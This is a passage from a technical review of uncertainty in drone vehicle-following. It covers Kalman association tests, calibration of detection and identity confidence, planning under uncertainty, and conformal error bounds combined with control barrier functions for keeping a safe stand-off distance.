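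In the road example, the precise detection gives 25/5 = 5, so the test rejects it and the estimate does not move. The vague detection gives 25/20 = 1.25, so the test accepts it and the estimate moves 1 metre. This is reasonable if the variances are correct, because a precise detector is rarely 5 metres off and the box probably belongs to another vehicle.

An incorrect variance setting can make the test reject correct detections or accept the wrong car. Suppose the detector's true variance is 16 m², but an engineer has entered 1 m². The test then rejects every jump of more than 4.4 metres, which discards about a third of the correct detections instead of 5%. If the two values are swapped, the test accepts jumps of up to 8.8 metres, which is enough to admit the next car in a queue of cars spaced 7 metres apart from centre to centre.

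### Where the variances come from

Engineers usually choose the variances from experience and rules of thumb, according to the survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025). They often set the detector's variance to its mean squared error on a training set, as *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* notes. This gives a sharp, nearby car the same variance as a blurred, distant one.

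Several trackers adjust the variance for each detection. *Deep LG-Track* (2025) increases it as the detection score falls. *Edge-Aware Thermal Infrared UAV Swarm Tracking* (2026) increases it when a box is geometrically inconsistent with the track. *Easy-Poly* (2025) weights the update by the detection score and also increases the variance when the jump is large. *UTrack* instead gives the filter a variance estimated for each box.

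Using the detection score gives too much weight to confident errors. A wrong box with a high score gets a small variance and a large gain, so it moves the track further than a box whose low score reflects its uncertainty.

Setting the detection's variance by the size of the jump gives some protection against this. If a 5-metre jump raises the variance from 1 to 16 m², the estimate moves 1 metre instead of 4. But the track will lag if the car really has braked hard. Increasing the variance before the association test also lets the same jump pass a test it would otherwise have failed.

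### When a detection justifies a command

Even a well-placed box may not justify a flight command. The decision depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the detection is right, Cw the cost of acting when it is wrong, and Cm the cost of holding back when it is right. Assume the correct choices cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × Cw, and the expected cost of holding is p × Cm. Acting is cheaper when:

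p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

Suppose following the wrong car wastes 60 seconds before the drone finds the right one, while holding back from the right car means 10 seconds of catching up. The drone should follow a detected car only if p, the probability that it is the right one, exceeds 60/70, or about 0.86.

Under this rule, an overconfident score can make the drone act when it should hold. In the calibration example in the previous section, boxes with scores around 0.90 contained a vehicle only 80% of the time. The drone acts on these boxes because 0.90 is above the threshold. Over 100 such detections, acting wastes 20 × 60 = 1,200 seconds, while holding would waste 80 × 10 = 800. Calibration matters most for scores near the threshold. A score of 0.99 with a true probability of 0.90, for example, would not change the decision, because both numbers are above the threshold.

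Different commands need different thresholds. Turning the camera towards the wrong car might waste only 2 seconds, which gives a threshold of 2/12, or about 0.17. A detection with an even chance of being right would therefore justify a turn but not an approach. A fixed threshold of 0.5, which some of the systems described earlier use, is right only if both mistakes are equally bad.

The threshold also falls over time, because holding back loses more time as the car drives away. Once holding back loses 60 seconds, the threshold drops to 0.5. The drone therefore accepts weaker detections the longer it waits, which is risky when the target is out of sight and a look-alike is the only candidate.

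### How covariance shrinks around the wrong car

In the Kalman update, the new variance depends on P and R but not on the measured position z, so the variance shrinks by the same amount whether the detection is close to the prediction or far from it. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states more generally that when a Kalman filter combines two estimates, the resulting covariance is never larger than either of the originals.

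Suppose a van overtakes the target and hides it, and the detector draws a box around the van, 3 metres from the target's predicted position. If the variances are still 4 and 1 m² and we ignore motion between frames, the association test gives 9/5 = 1.8, and the box passes. The estimate moves 2.4 metres towards the van, and its variance falls to 0.8 m². A second box around the van moves the estimate another 0.27 metres and reduces the variance to 0.44 m².

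Now the target reappears exactly where the filter first predicted. It is 2.67 metres from the current estimate, so the test gives 7.1/1.44 = 4.9 and rejects it. Two frames of the wrong vehicle were enough to make the test reject the right one. Real filters add some variance in every frame to allow for the vehicle's motion. The variance then shrinks more slowly, but this does not show that the filter has switched to another vehicle.

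Low covariance shows that recent detections fit the track, but they also fit when the track is on the wrong vehicle. A drone that changes flight mode only when covariance grows will not react when the track switches to the wrong vehicle. *Albireo* (2026), a video system, saves computing power by using covariance growth to decide when to run its detector, so low covariance after an identity switch would not make it run the detector sooner.

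Covariance can also become too small because of approximation. A standard Kalman filter assumes linear relationships, but box area does not vary linearly with distance. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) explains that in nonlinear filters the real errors fall more slowly than the calculated ones, which leaves the filter less able to correct itself later. A common remedy is to inflate the covariance. The paper proposes recalculating it after each update and undoing harmful updates.

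Inflating the variance would help only partly in the van example. Doubling it would bring the right car's result down to 3.8, just inside the limit. But the van's box would still be closer to the estimate, so a tracker that picks the nearest match would stay with the van.

### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

The Kalman filter treats the error in each detection as independent of the errors before it. If 30 detections of a stationary vehicle, taken over one second of video, each have an independent error with a variance of 1 m², their average has a standard deviation of 0.18 metres. But suppose half of the variance comes from an offset that stays the same in every frame, such as a wrong assumption about the vehicle's size. Averaging cannot remove the offset, so the true standard deviation is 0.72 metres, and the filter would understate its error by a factor of four.

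*Observation-Centric SORT* (2022) calls it reasonable to assume that errors in different frames are independent for detections, but not for the filter's predictions, because each prediction builds on the last. It calculates that ten frames without a detection can shift the predicted position by as much as the object's size, even if the position variance is only one pixel. Independence may be a fair assumption for small, random movements of a box's edges, but it is much harder to defend for missed and false detections, because nearly identical images tend to produce the same mistake.

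Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show how large the effect can be. In road data recorded by a car's laser scanner, a detector repeatedly mistook a group of objects that included a bicycle, a signpost and barrier poles for a vehicle. Each detection had a score of only about 0.15. In a simplified calculation with four such detections, a tracker that assumes independent errors arrives at a 99.8% probability that a vehicle is there:

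0.15⁴ / (0.15⁴ + 0.01³) = 0.998

The 0.01 is the assumed relative chance of another false detection in the same spot. Four weak, nearly identical pieces of evidence have produced near-certainty.

Missed detections have the opposite effect. Motro and Ghosh describe a real car that the detector had followed for some time and then missed in three consecutive frames. If the tracker treats each miss as independent, with a probability of 5%, the probability that the car exists falls from 0.999 to 0.11. If the tracker allows for misses that persist, it falls only to 0.875.

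Their tracker gives false objects their own tracks and separates them from real vehicles on the assumption that false objects rarely move and rarely persist when the viewing angle changes. This raised MOTA from 81.4% to 86.6% with a strong detector and from 60.6% to 74.7% with a weaker one. Allowing for persistent misses added at most 1.3 points in either case. For a drone, the method should help with a shed mistaken for a car, but not with a second car that moves and looks real from every side.

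Position errors can repeat too. Ahmed and Frémont report median detection errors of 2.2 to 4.7 metres, depending on the container, but the errors for each container typically varied by only 0.2 to 0.4 metres, which suggests a steady offset. After they combined the drones' estimates, the covariance implied a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 metres in each direction, while the median error was 3.5 metres. They describe their covariances as conservative, and their fusion method guards against counting shared information twice, but it does not remove an offset in the detections themselves. A second fusion method they compared had a slightly smaller covariance but a larger root-mean-square error (4.7 metres against 4.1).

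Gurung and Sathananthan (2026), in *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals*, measured the effect of understated uncertainty in a simulation where a mobile-phone mast tracks three drones by using 5G signals as radar. The errors in vertical angle contained an offset that stayed with each drone. A single measurement gave altitude with a standard deviation of 13 to 23 metres, but the filter's own figure was 5 to 16 metres. When the researchers kept the filter's altitude variance from falling below the value for a single measurement, the spread of altitude errors for one drone fell from 18.5 to 7.3 metres. The larger variance kept the filter from settling on an early, wrong estimate.

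### Confidence in the detection, the track and the identity

The same radar system calculates a confidence value for every detection from the signal strength. Gurung and Sathananthan define this value as the probability that a target is present at that spot at that moment, not the probability that a track has followed a real object throughout or that an identity number has stayed with the same object. They publish no confidence values for tracks or identities because they have not calibrated either.

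Their results show how far these quantities can differ. In 73.7% of the measurement intervals, two drones had the same nearest detection. One drone had a detection of its own in 72.7% of intervals, but the system tracked it to within 20 metres only 12.9% of the time. In one replayed flight, the three drones appeared in the receiving system as four separate objects. A receiver that added up detection confidence over the life of a track would overstate that confidence most where targets were closest together.

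Summary scores can stay almost the same when identity errors increase. When Gurung and Sathananthan changed one drone's path so that it stayed close to another as seen from the mast, identity switches rose from 3.0 to 8.6 per flight, but IDF1, a standard measure of how consistently a tracker assigns identities, fell only from 0.43 to 0.42. They also tested a setting that made it easier to start new tracks, which raised the share of time with an accurate track from 41.5% to 57.9%. They turned it off because it also increased identity switches from 3.0 to 11.2 per flight.

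That choice makes even more sense for a drone that follows one vehicle, because the drone can respond to a lost track with a fallback, but an identity switch triggers no response. The study's exact figures will not apply to cameras, because it simulated only two sets of flight paths and because radar merges nearby targets differently from an image detector.

The drone must combine all of these probabilities before comparing the result with the cost-based threshold of 0.86. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an identity switch each time another car passes close to the target. After 20 such encounters, the chance that the drone has followed the right car throughout is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. The detector may still give the car in view a score of 0.95. If that score is well calibrated and the two probabilities are independent, the chance of a correct detection of the right car is 0.95 × 0.67, or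 about 0.64. That is well below the threshold, although the detection score alone would exceed it.

To calibrate identity confidence, researchers need recordings in which they know which object each detection belongs to. They can then check how often tracks with a confidence of, say, 0.9 are following the right object.

### Planning to reduce uncertainty

A drone with an uncertain detection can zoom in, move or wait for a better view. A planner compares these options using a belief state, which assigns a probability to each situation the drone might be in. After each observation, the software multiplies each situation's probability by how likely the observation would be in that situation, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

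Suppose the target is one of two white vans, A or B, with equal probability. In a wide view of van A, the detector reports a match 60% of the time if A is the target and 20% of the time if it is not. A match therefore raises the probability of A to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. In a zoomed view, the detector's match rates are 90% and 5%, so a match raises the probability to 0.95. Only a match in the zoomed view passes the threshold of 0.86, but zooming takes time and the drone may lose sight of van B.

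The formal version of this problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of the possible states, actions and observations, the probabilities that connect them, and a reward for each outcome. A solution specifies the best action for every belief state. Rasul and Yoon (2026) note in *Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV* that exact solutions are often infeasible to compute except in toy problems. Their planner approximates one by simulating many possible sequences of actions and observations.

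Rasul and Yoon's simulated drone stays at its cruising height and searches for a stationary target by turning and zooming its camera. The planner updates its belief about the target's location using a record of hits and false alarms for each apparent size, rather than the detector's score, because scores become unreliable when apparent size varies widely. It runs an ensemble of detectors, which takes more computation, only once the belief is concentrated on one place. The drone found targets in significantly fewer steps than with conventional methods for small objects. A moving vehicle would be harder to find, because the belief would spread out between looks.

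Planners can also choose where to fly to identify a target. Serra-Gómez, Montijano and colleagues (2022), in *Active Classification of Moving Targets with Learned Control Policies*, trained a neural network to pick viewpoints from which a drone could classify moving targets. The software combines successive classifications by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling. If there are two classes and three looks each give the same one a probability of 0.8, the combined probability is 0.985, which passes the system's threshold of 0.95. Using that threshold implies that a wrong classification is 19 times as bad as a missed one.

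Multiplying probabilities in this way is only safe if the looks are independent. Three frames from one position may repeat the same mistake, which a view from another side is more likely to reveal. In photorealistic simulations with up to 40 pedestrians, fewer than 3% of classifications were wrong on average. But the drone received each image already matched to the correct pedestrian, so it could not confuse one person with another. For the photorealistic tests, Serra-Gómez and colleagues also replaced wrong classifications during training with equal probabilities for every class, so the network never trained on confident errors.

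Ahmed and Frémont use a simpler rule. Their drones consider a ring of hovering points around a container and choose the one with the greatest expected reduction in covariance per metre of travel. All points on the ring are the same distance from the container's estimated position, and the noise model depends only on distance, so the expected reduction is the same at every point and each drone simply chooses the nearest safe one. The rule does not account for the fact that one side of a container, or a car, may be easier to recognise than another.

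When a drone loses sight of a vehicle, its planner can use the vehicle's likely destination to decide where to look. *Intent-informed UAV tracking for evasive targets in urban environments* (Ban, 2026) describes a method that infers probable destinations from the vehicle's path so far, predicts routes to them and chooses the flight path that maximises the chance of detecting the vehicle again. In simulation, this improved both search and tracking.

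### A planner for several targets

*Hierarchical Planning for Long-Horizon Multi-Target Tracking Under Target Motion Uncertainty* (Yuan, Moon and colleagues, 2025) studies a drone that must track several widely separated targets but can usually see only one at a time. Uncertainty about each target's position grows while the target is out of view and shrinks when the drone finds it again.

The planner works at two levels. The lower level has the drone search for one target by flying an outward spiral over the ellipse where the target probably is, and it moves the spiral with the target's predicted motion. It also estimates the chance of finding the target. The area the drone has covered grows steadily, but the ellipse grows faster and faster, so further searching eventually stops helping. In one example, that point came after 53 seconds, with a 74.6% chance of having found the target. In simulations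 of single targets, the estimated chances differed from the actual success rates by 2.5% to 5.5% on average.

The upper level decides which target to look for next. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of searches and favours those that leave the least uncertainty at the end. Each simulated mission lasted 900 seconds, and each round of planning could take up to 30 seconds on a desktop processor.

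Yuan and colleagues report 11% to 70% less final uncertainty than three earlier planners. These percentages are hard to interpret because they refer to a sum of logarithms. Converted to metres, the typical standard deviation per target is about 6 metres with two targets, compared with 160 metres for an earlier planner called ARVI. With six targets, it is about 107 metres, compared with 205 metres for ARVI. The advantage shrinks as targets are added because the tree search has more sequences to examine in the same time.

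The planner assumes that the drone always detects a target in its field of view and never mistakes another object for it. The flight test relied on the same assumption. A real quadrotor alternated between two simulated targets that started 20 metres apart and moved at 3 m/s, and the software counted each as detected once it came into view. The flight showed that the aircraft could follow the planned paths, but it did not test a detector.

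The chance of success would be lower with a real detector. If the detector found the target on 70% of passes, the 74.6% in the example would fall to about 52%. False detections would be worse, because the planner would shrink the ellipse around the wrong place and send the drone to look for a different target.

### One estimate or the whole distribution

Most following drones treat their current estimate of the target as true and steer by it. This is provably optimal for a linear system with Gaussian noise and a penalty that grows with the square of the error. The proof assumes that the drone's movements do not affect how well it can measure the target. That assumption fails in vehicle following, because the drone can lose sight of the car by turning the wrong way.

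A single estimate also works badly when either of two vehicles could be the target. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the target is the vehicle 20 metres to the left and a 40% chance that it is the one 20 metres to the right. The average position is 4 metres left of centre, where there is no vehicle. Steering towards the more likely vehicle is wrong 40% of the time. A planner that uses the whole distribution could keep both vehicles in view until one turned or showed a distinctive side.

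This kind of planning usually takes more computing, although training a network can do much of it in advance. The times below come from different computers and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Method | Decision | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman update (Gurung and Sathananthan) | Update the position estimates | 0.58 milliseconds |
| Trained network (Serra-Gómez and colleagues) | Choose the next viewpoint | Under 4 milliseconds, after about 128 million training steps |
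| Tree search (Yuan and colleagues) | Choose the next target to search for | Up to 30 seconds |

A tree search that takes 30 seconds is too slow to steer the drone from frame to frame, because a car at 15 m/s travels 450 metres in that time. Yuan and colleagues avoid the delay by planning the next search while the drone carries out the current one. A vehicle-following drone could divide the work similarly, using a Kalman filter and a simple controller for each frame, and a slower planner to decide things like when to change viewpoint or where to search.

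Planning with the whole distribution helps only if the distribution includes the possibility of a mistake. Suppose the software gives a 1% chance that the drone is following the wrong car, and the camera then picks up a detail that is 20 times more likely on the wrong car than on the right one. The chance of a mistake rises to 17%, and a second, independent detail of the same strength raises it to 80%. If the software had started with a 0% chance, nothing the camera recorded could have raised it.

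## Controllers proved safe under bounded perception error

A Kalman filter limits how far one detection moves the drone, but it does not guarantee a minimum distance from the vehicle. To prove that the drone will keep its distance, engineers need a bound on the perception error, such as a maximum error of 4 metres in the distance estimate, and a controller that stays safe for every error within that bound. They can use conformal prediction to derive the bound from past errors, and a control barrier function to turn it into a limit on flight commands.

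### An error bound from 99 past errors

Split conformal prediction works with any detector and needs no retraining. Engineers split their labelled images into a training set and a calibration set, and use the calibration set only to measure errors. From those errors they can calculate a bound on the distance error, such as one that fails 10% of the time.

1. Take 99 calibration images with a measured true distance to the vehicle.
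2. Run the detector on each image and record the size of the distance error.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Use the 90th smallest as the bound. If it is 4 metres, the bound is 4 metres.

A new image adds a 100th error. If the image resembles the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The error is within the bound if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. The errors do not need to follow a bell curve or any other known distribution.

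Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, give the general rule. For n calibration errors and a miss rate δ, the bound is the error with this rank:

rank = (n + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

If the rank is higher than n, there is no finite bound. A finite bound with a miss rate of 1% therefore requires at least 99 errors, and with exactly 99 the bound is the largest of them. A miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

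The formal term for "resembles" is exchangeability, which means that the images would be equally likely to appear in any order. A hundred images drawn at random from the same set of flights are exchangeable, but a set of ninety-nine images from summer afternoons and one from a winter morning is not.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues explain in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) that the 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets and new images, so an unlucky calibration set gives a bound that holds less often. With 99 errors, the true coverage usually falls between about 87% and 93%. The average can also hide poor coverage on some kinds of image. If one image in ten shows woodland, a bound that holds for 95% of the other images and only 45% of the woodland images still reaches 90% overall.

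### From one frame to a whole flight

At 10 frames per second, a drone processes 600 frames in a minute. With a miss rate of 10% per frame, the expected number of errors larger than the bound is 60, whether the errors are scattered or clustered.

One way to cover the whole minute is to divide the 10% among its 600 frames, which allows each frame a miss rate of 1 in 6,000. This requires at least 5,999 calibration errors, ideally from separate flights, because neighbouring frames from one flight tend to have the same error.

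Engineers can instead treat each flight as a single sample. They make 99 one-minute calibration flights, record the largest error in each, and use the 90th smallest of these maximums as the bound. In 90% of similar new flights, the error never exceeds this bound. Suganda and Hu use this method.

The bound is larger than a per-frame bound because one bad frame sets the maximum error for its whole flight. If the tracker jumps to a vehicle 50 metres away in 10 of the 99 flights, the 90th smallest maximum error is one of those jumps, and the resulting bound of about 50 metres is useless for keeping a distance of 20 metres.

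### Error bounds for detectors

Andéol and colleagues set limits for a detector's score, box and class in sequence. Their software first lowers the score threshold until it keeps enough boxes for the real objects in the calibration images. It then adds a margin to each remaining box and lists the classes its object might belong to. These later steps depend on the score threshold because the software cannot enlarge a box it has discarded.

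They tested the method on everyday photographs, using 2,500 for calibration and 2,500 for testing, and aimed to keep the joint error in box and class to at most 10%. The size of the boxes depended on what counted as covering an object. When boxes had to contain 95% of each object's area on average, those from a detector called DETR became 1.06 times as wide and tall on average. When 95% of objects had to be entirely inside their boxes, the factor was 1.58.

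How much the boxes grew also depended on the detector and the settings. With a looser target of 20% and the easier area rule, DETR's boxes hardly grew, while YOLOv8's grew 2.6-fold. With one common way of pairing boxes with objects, DETR's boxes grew more than 24-fold, making them too large to be useful.

The guarantee covers only real objects and sets no limit on false detections. In the main tests, DETR kept an average of 19 to 26 boxes per image. In a photograph of two zebras, the output included a third box around both animals. For a drone following a car, the guarantee means that one of the boxes probably contains the car, but it doesn't identify which one.

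*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* sets a separate bound for each of the four coordinates of a box. If each bound fails for 10% of boxes, the failures affect at most 40% of boxes, so all four bounds hold for at least 60%. On driving images from the KITTI dataset, all four held for 76% to 77% of boxes, because several bounds often fail on the same box.

The same experiment compared fixed margins with adaptive ones, which grow with the detector's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Coverage was nearly equal, but the enlarged boxes overlapped the true ones by 77% with adaptive margins and 68% with fixed ones. A stricter guarantee of 80% reduced these figures to 70% and 59%. The method also lists the possible classes for each object and uses the widest margin that any of them requires. On KITTI, where the detector classified more than 99% of objects correctly, the lists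 contained 1.77 classes on average.

In a further test, the researchers used a detector trained on one set of driving images to process unusual road scenes from another. They calibrated the bounds on 80% of the new images, and coverage stayed between 69% and 72%. This suggests that a drone team could recalibrate an old detector for a new place by labeling images from that place, but it does not show that a bound calibrated in the old place would still hold.

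*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) tested margins around detection boxes on images of runways taken from approaching aircraft. Two small YOLO detectors scored 97% and 98% average precision under the usual overlap rule. When a box also had to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to about 1%. Adding margins calibrated for 70% coverage raised them to between 53% and 57%. Each image contained only one runway, so the detectors never had to choose between similar targets.

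| Study | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage | Effect on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andéol and colleagues | 90%, box and class | 90.0–91.7% | 1.06 to 1.63 times as wide and tall |
| *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* | 60%, box | 76–77% | 68–77% overlap with the true box |
| Zouzou and colleagues | 70%, box | 73.9–77.1% | 1.11 to 1.16 times as wide and tall |

These margins lower the estimated distance to the vehicle, which helps a drone that must not come too close. If the enlarged box contains the vehicle's true box, the vehicle is at least as far away as the software calculates from the enlarged box. With boxes enlarged to 1.16 times their original width and height, a car estimated at 20 metres from its original box is at least 17.2 metres away. This holds only if the software knows the car's size and nothing hides part of the car.

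Fixed pixel margins work poorly at long range. Zouzou and colleagues' margins averaged 7 to 9 pixels per side, which is small for runway boxes about 190 pixels across. But the car in the earlier example fills only about 29 by 10 pixels at 60 metres. With 9 pixels added to every side, the box would guarantee only that the car is at least 28 metres away.

### A barrier at the stand-off distance

A control barrier function is a function of the state, usually written h, that is positive where the drone is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a drone that must stay at least 20 metres from a car, a simple choice is:

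h = d − 20

Here d is the distance to the car in metres. The drone may reduce h, but only at a rate that depends on how much of it is left:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

Suppose γ is 0.5 per second. At 30 metres, h is 10, so the drone may close the distance at up to 5 m/s. The limit falls to 2 m/s at 24 metres and zero at 20 metres, so a drone that always obeys it never comes closer than 20 metres. The limit applies to the drone's speed relative to the car, so behind a car moving at 15 m/s, a drone at 30 metres may fly at up to 20 m/s.

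Engineers can add this rule to an existing controller as a safety filter. In each cycle, the filter issues the permitted command closest to the one the controller requested. If the limit is 3 m/s, the filter leaves a requested approach speed of 2 m/s unchanged and reduces a request for 4 m/s to 3 m/s. The command gates described earlier can only issue or withhold a command, while a filter can also change it.

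All this assumes the drone knows the true distance. If its estimate may exceed the true distance by up to 4 metres, the filter subtracts 4 metres before applying the rule. The table shows the highest permitted approach speed for different error bounds. A negative value means the drone must move away at least that fast.

| Estimated distance | No error bound | 4-metre bound | 8-metre bound |
|---|---|---|---|
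| 40 m | 10 m/s | 8 m/s | 6 m/s |
| 30 m | 5 m/s | 3 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 24 m | 2 m/s | 0 m/s | −2 m/s |

When the drone estimates that the car is 30 metres away, the true distance may be as little as 26 metres. The rule for true distances permits 3 m/s at 26 metres, which matches the value in the table, so the drone is safe even in the worst case. However, it has to stay at least 24 metres away by its own estimate.

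The drone also has to estimate the car's speed. If that estimate could be 2 m/s too high, the limit at 30 metres drops from 3 m/s to 1 m/s. Delay also reduces the margin. With the 764-millisecond round trip of the consumer drone described earlier, a drone approaching at 3 m/s covers another 2.3 metres before it reacts to an image.

A larger error bound is not always safer, because a following drone usually has to stay within a maximum distance too, or it will lose the car. If the limits are 20 and 40 metres, a 4-metre bound means the estimated distance must stay between 24 and 36 metres. With a 10-metre bound, the estimate must be exactly 30 metres, and with a larger bound, no estimate guarantees that the true distance is within both limits.

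### Keeping the system near its training data

The table takes the error bound as given, but the perception error may depend on where the drone flies, which in turn depends on the perception error. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni et al., 2019) proves conditions under which the error stays bounded despite this feedback. It assumes that the dynamics are known and linear, that the image depends only on the system's state, and that close to the training data, the perception error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the nearest training example.

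Let R be the largest error on the training data, S the most that the error grows per metre away from it, and D the distance from the training data that the system would reach with perfect perception. Let G be the controller's sensitivity, the most that the system can move off course for each metre of perception error. The two inequalities in the proof then combine into:

error ≤ (R + S × D) / (1 − S × G)

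If R = 0.5 metres, S = 0.1, D = 3 metres and G = 2, the error is at most 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 metre. That error can push the system another 2 metres off course, so it stays within 5 metres of its training data. The growth limit S must therefore apply up to at least 5 metres from that data. If S were 0.5, then S × G would be 1 and the formula would give no bound, because each error could cause another just as large.

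A designer can therefore improve safety by using a less sensitive controller with the same detector, but that controller will follow its planned path less closely. For one class of systems, Dean and colleagues also proved that the limit on sensitivity is necessary, because some perception errors make the system unstable if the controller exceeds it.

Tests in the driving simulator CARLA compared controllers designed with the sensitivity limit to standard controllers, using dashboard images of 800 by 600 pixels. One perception system matched each image to a database of about 200 reference images, and another used a neural network trained on about 30,000 images. Over 200 runs, the controllers with the limit stayed near the training data, while the standard controllers drifted away from it until perception failed.

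For vehicle following, the hardest assumption to accept is that the image depends only on the state. A car 20 metres ahead looks different in fog, at dusk or against trees. Tests by Dadboud and colleagues showed that a new background alone can make a detector miss almost every target. The perception error can therefore be large even when the drone is at the same distance and angle as in training.

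### When the command itself adds risk

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended barrier functions to nonlinear systems with imperfect perception. Their rule subtracts a safety margin from the estimated rate of change of h:

estimated rate of change of h − ε × (a + b × size of command) ≥ −γ × h

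Here ε is the bound on the perception error, and a and b measure how sharply the terms in the rule can change with the state. The paper allows a more general function of h on the right-hand side. The margin grows with the command because an error in the estimated state can also cause an error in the command's predicted effect. Suppose a drone is set to circle a car at 10 m/s and a constant distance. If its estimate of the car's direction is off by 6 degrees, it may approach the car at about 1 m/s. If it circles at 5 m/s, the same error may make it approach at about 0.5 m/s.

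The proof requires an upper limit on the error that holds for every image, while machine-learning tests usually measure average error. Dean and colleagues derived how many training images each part of the safe region needs. In their model, part of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nearby training images, so halving that part takes four times as many images.

The simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that balances by tilting, had to keep its tilt within limits. A model trained on 800 images estimated its tilt and position from a fixed camera's view. With an ordinary barrier function, the vehicle left the safe region, although its largest estimation error was only 0.183. With the new rule and an assumed error bound of 0.2, it stayed inside. The largest error this time was 0.201, slightly above the bound, so the proof does not cover the run.

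The theorem also requires that every image correspond to exactly one state. A car hidden behind a hedge breaks this condition because the same image fits many positions of the car. The filter may also find no command that satisfies the rule. In that case, Dean and colleagues' practical version accepts a small violation and penalises it heavily. The drone always gets a command, but the guarantee no longer holds in these cases, which may be when the drone most needs it.

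### A learned error region and a real landing

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) obtained the error bound differently, by training a neural network to output an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that should contain a target's true position. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the target, and also large ones, because an ellipsoid that filled the whole room would never miss but would be useless for steering. The method requires only pairs of estimated and true values, so engineers can add the network to existing perception software.

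The theorem bounds how often the ellipsoid misses if the training examples are independent and come from the same conditions as the flight. The bound includes a term that grows with the ratio of network parameters to training examples. This term can exceed 100% for a large network, so the measured miss rate is more informative.

That rate was below 0.2% on test data. At the camera's 60 frames per second, 0.2% would still mean about seven misses a minute. When Sun and colleagues changed the perception software's settings, they found that the ellipsoids depended closely on the settings used in training, so an engineer who changes the detector would need to retrain the network.

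Sun and colleagues then used it to land a real quadcopter. The aircraft had to reach a space 10 by 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high above a landing pad before switching off its motors. It landed safely with the ellipsoids, while a baseline controller without them failed.

This was the only flight among these studies, and it was much easier than following a car. The pad stood still and carried a printed marker similar to a QR code, and a motion-capture system measured the quadcopter's own position. Most of the perception error came from timing differences between the camera and that system. A drone that follows a car has the same kind of timing problem, and the car also moves while the software processes the image.

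### Keeping a leader in view

Suganda and Hu combined conformal bounds with barrier functions for a robot that follows another robot by camera. The follower had to stay between 0.3 and 3 metres from the leader and keep it within the camera's roughly 87-degree field of view. These limits give four barrier functions, two for distance and two for the left and right edges of the view. For the right edge, h is the remaining angle before the leader leaves the view.

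A depth camera measured the distance, and a neural network trained on 200,000 images estimated the leader's direction by choosing one of 21 angles. Errors were larger near the edge of the view. A single error bound for the whole view would therefore be too large in the middle or too small at the edge.

Suganda and Hu divided the possible positions into three risk regions according to the smallest of the four h values. They made 450 calibration runs and recorded the largest error of each run in each region. They allowed the bound to fail in 1% of runs near the limits, 10% in the middle region and 45% in the safest region, where an error rarely makes the follower lose the leader. The margin changes gradually between regions so that the robot does not jerk when it crosses a border.

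They tested the filter in the Gazebo simulator, with two wheeled robots on an oval track and 100 trials per method.

| Error bound | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Single bound from the safest region | 23% |
| Single bound from the riskiest region | 73% |
| Separate bound for each region | 95% |

The small single bound failed because it underestimated errors near the limits. The large one often left the filter with no permitted command, as happened with the 10-metre bound in the stand-off example. The comparison omits a moderate single bound calibrated on all three regions together. Such a bound might have beaten 73%, so the benefit of separate regions may be smaller than it appears in the table.

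The proof guarantees a success rate of only 44%, far less than 95%, because it adds the failure rates of the three regions (1%, 10% and 45%) and treats every error beyond its bound as a failure. A lower failure rate in the safest region would strengthen the guarantee, but it would enlarge the margin there and restrict the robot more.

The follower also received the leader's speed, turning rate and heading by radio. A drone following an ordinary car would instead have to estimate the car's motion from images and allow for errors in that estimate.

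### A safety filter changes the flights it was calibrated for

Conformal prediction needs calibration flights that resemble the new flight, but a safety filter changes how the drone flies. Dean and colleagues warned in 2019 that data collected with one controller may not represent the images the drone will capture under another. Suganda and Hu's proof assumes that the same controller flies the drone during calibration and in use. This is hard to arrange because the final controller contains margins that engineers can calculate only after calibration.

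In the stand-off example, suppose calibration flights at 20 metres give an error bound of 4 metres. The filter subtracts this bound and keeps the drone at 24 metres. But a given pixel error causes a distance error that grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the bound at 24 metres should be about 5.8 metres. Using that bound moves the drone out to 25.8 metres, where the bound must be larger still. The distance eventually settles at about 27.6 metres, with a bound of 7.6 metres, nearly twice the original.

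If the first bound is more than 5 metres, the process never settles, because the error grows faster than the filter can accommodate it. The 2019 proof bounds the same kind of feedback by limiting the controller's sensitivity.

Engineers could repeat the calibration with the filter switched on until the bound stops changing. They could also leave the filter unchanged and test it on new flights. If 59 independent flights pass without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate in similar flights is below 5%. Suganda and Hu's 95 successes in 100 trials are evidence of this kind. They support a higher success rate than the guaranteed 44%, but only for similar robots on a similar simulated track.

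### An error can choose its own margin

Suganda and Hu's filter picks the risk region from the estimated position, because the true position is unknown. Suppose the leader is 40 degrees to the right, near the edge of the view at about 43 degrees, but the network estimates 15 degrees. The filter then classifies the situation as safe and applies its smallest margin, although the error is 25 degrees.

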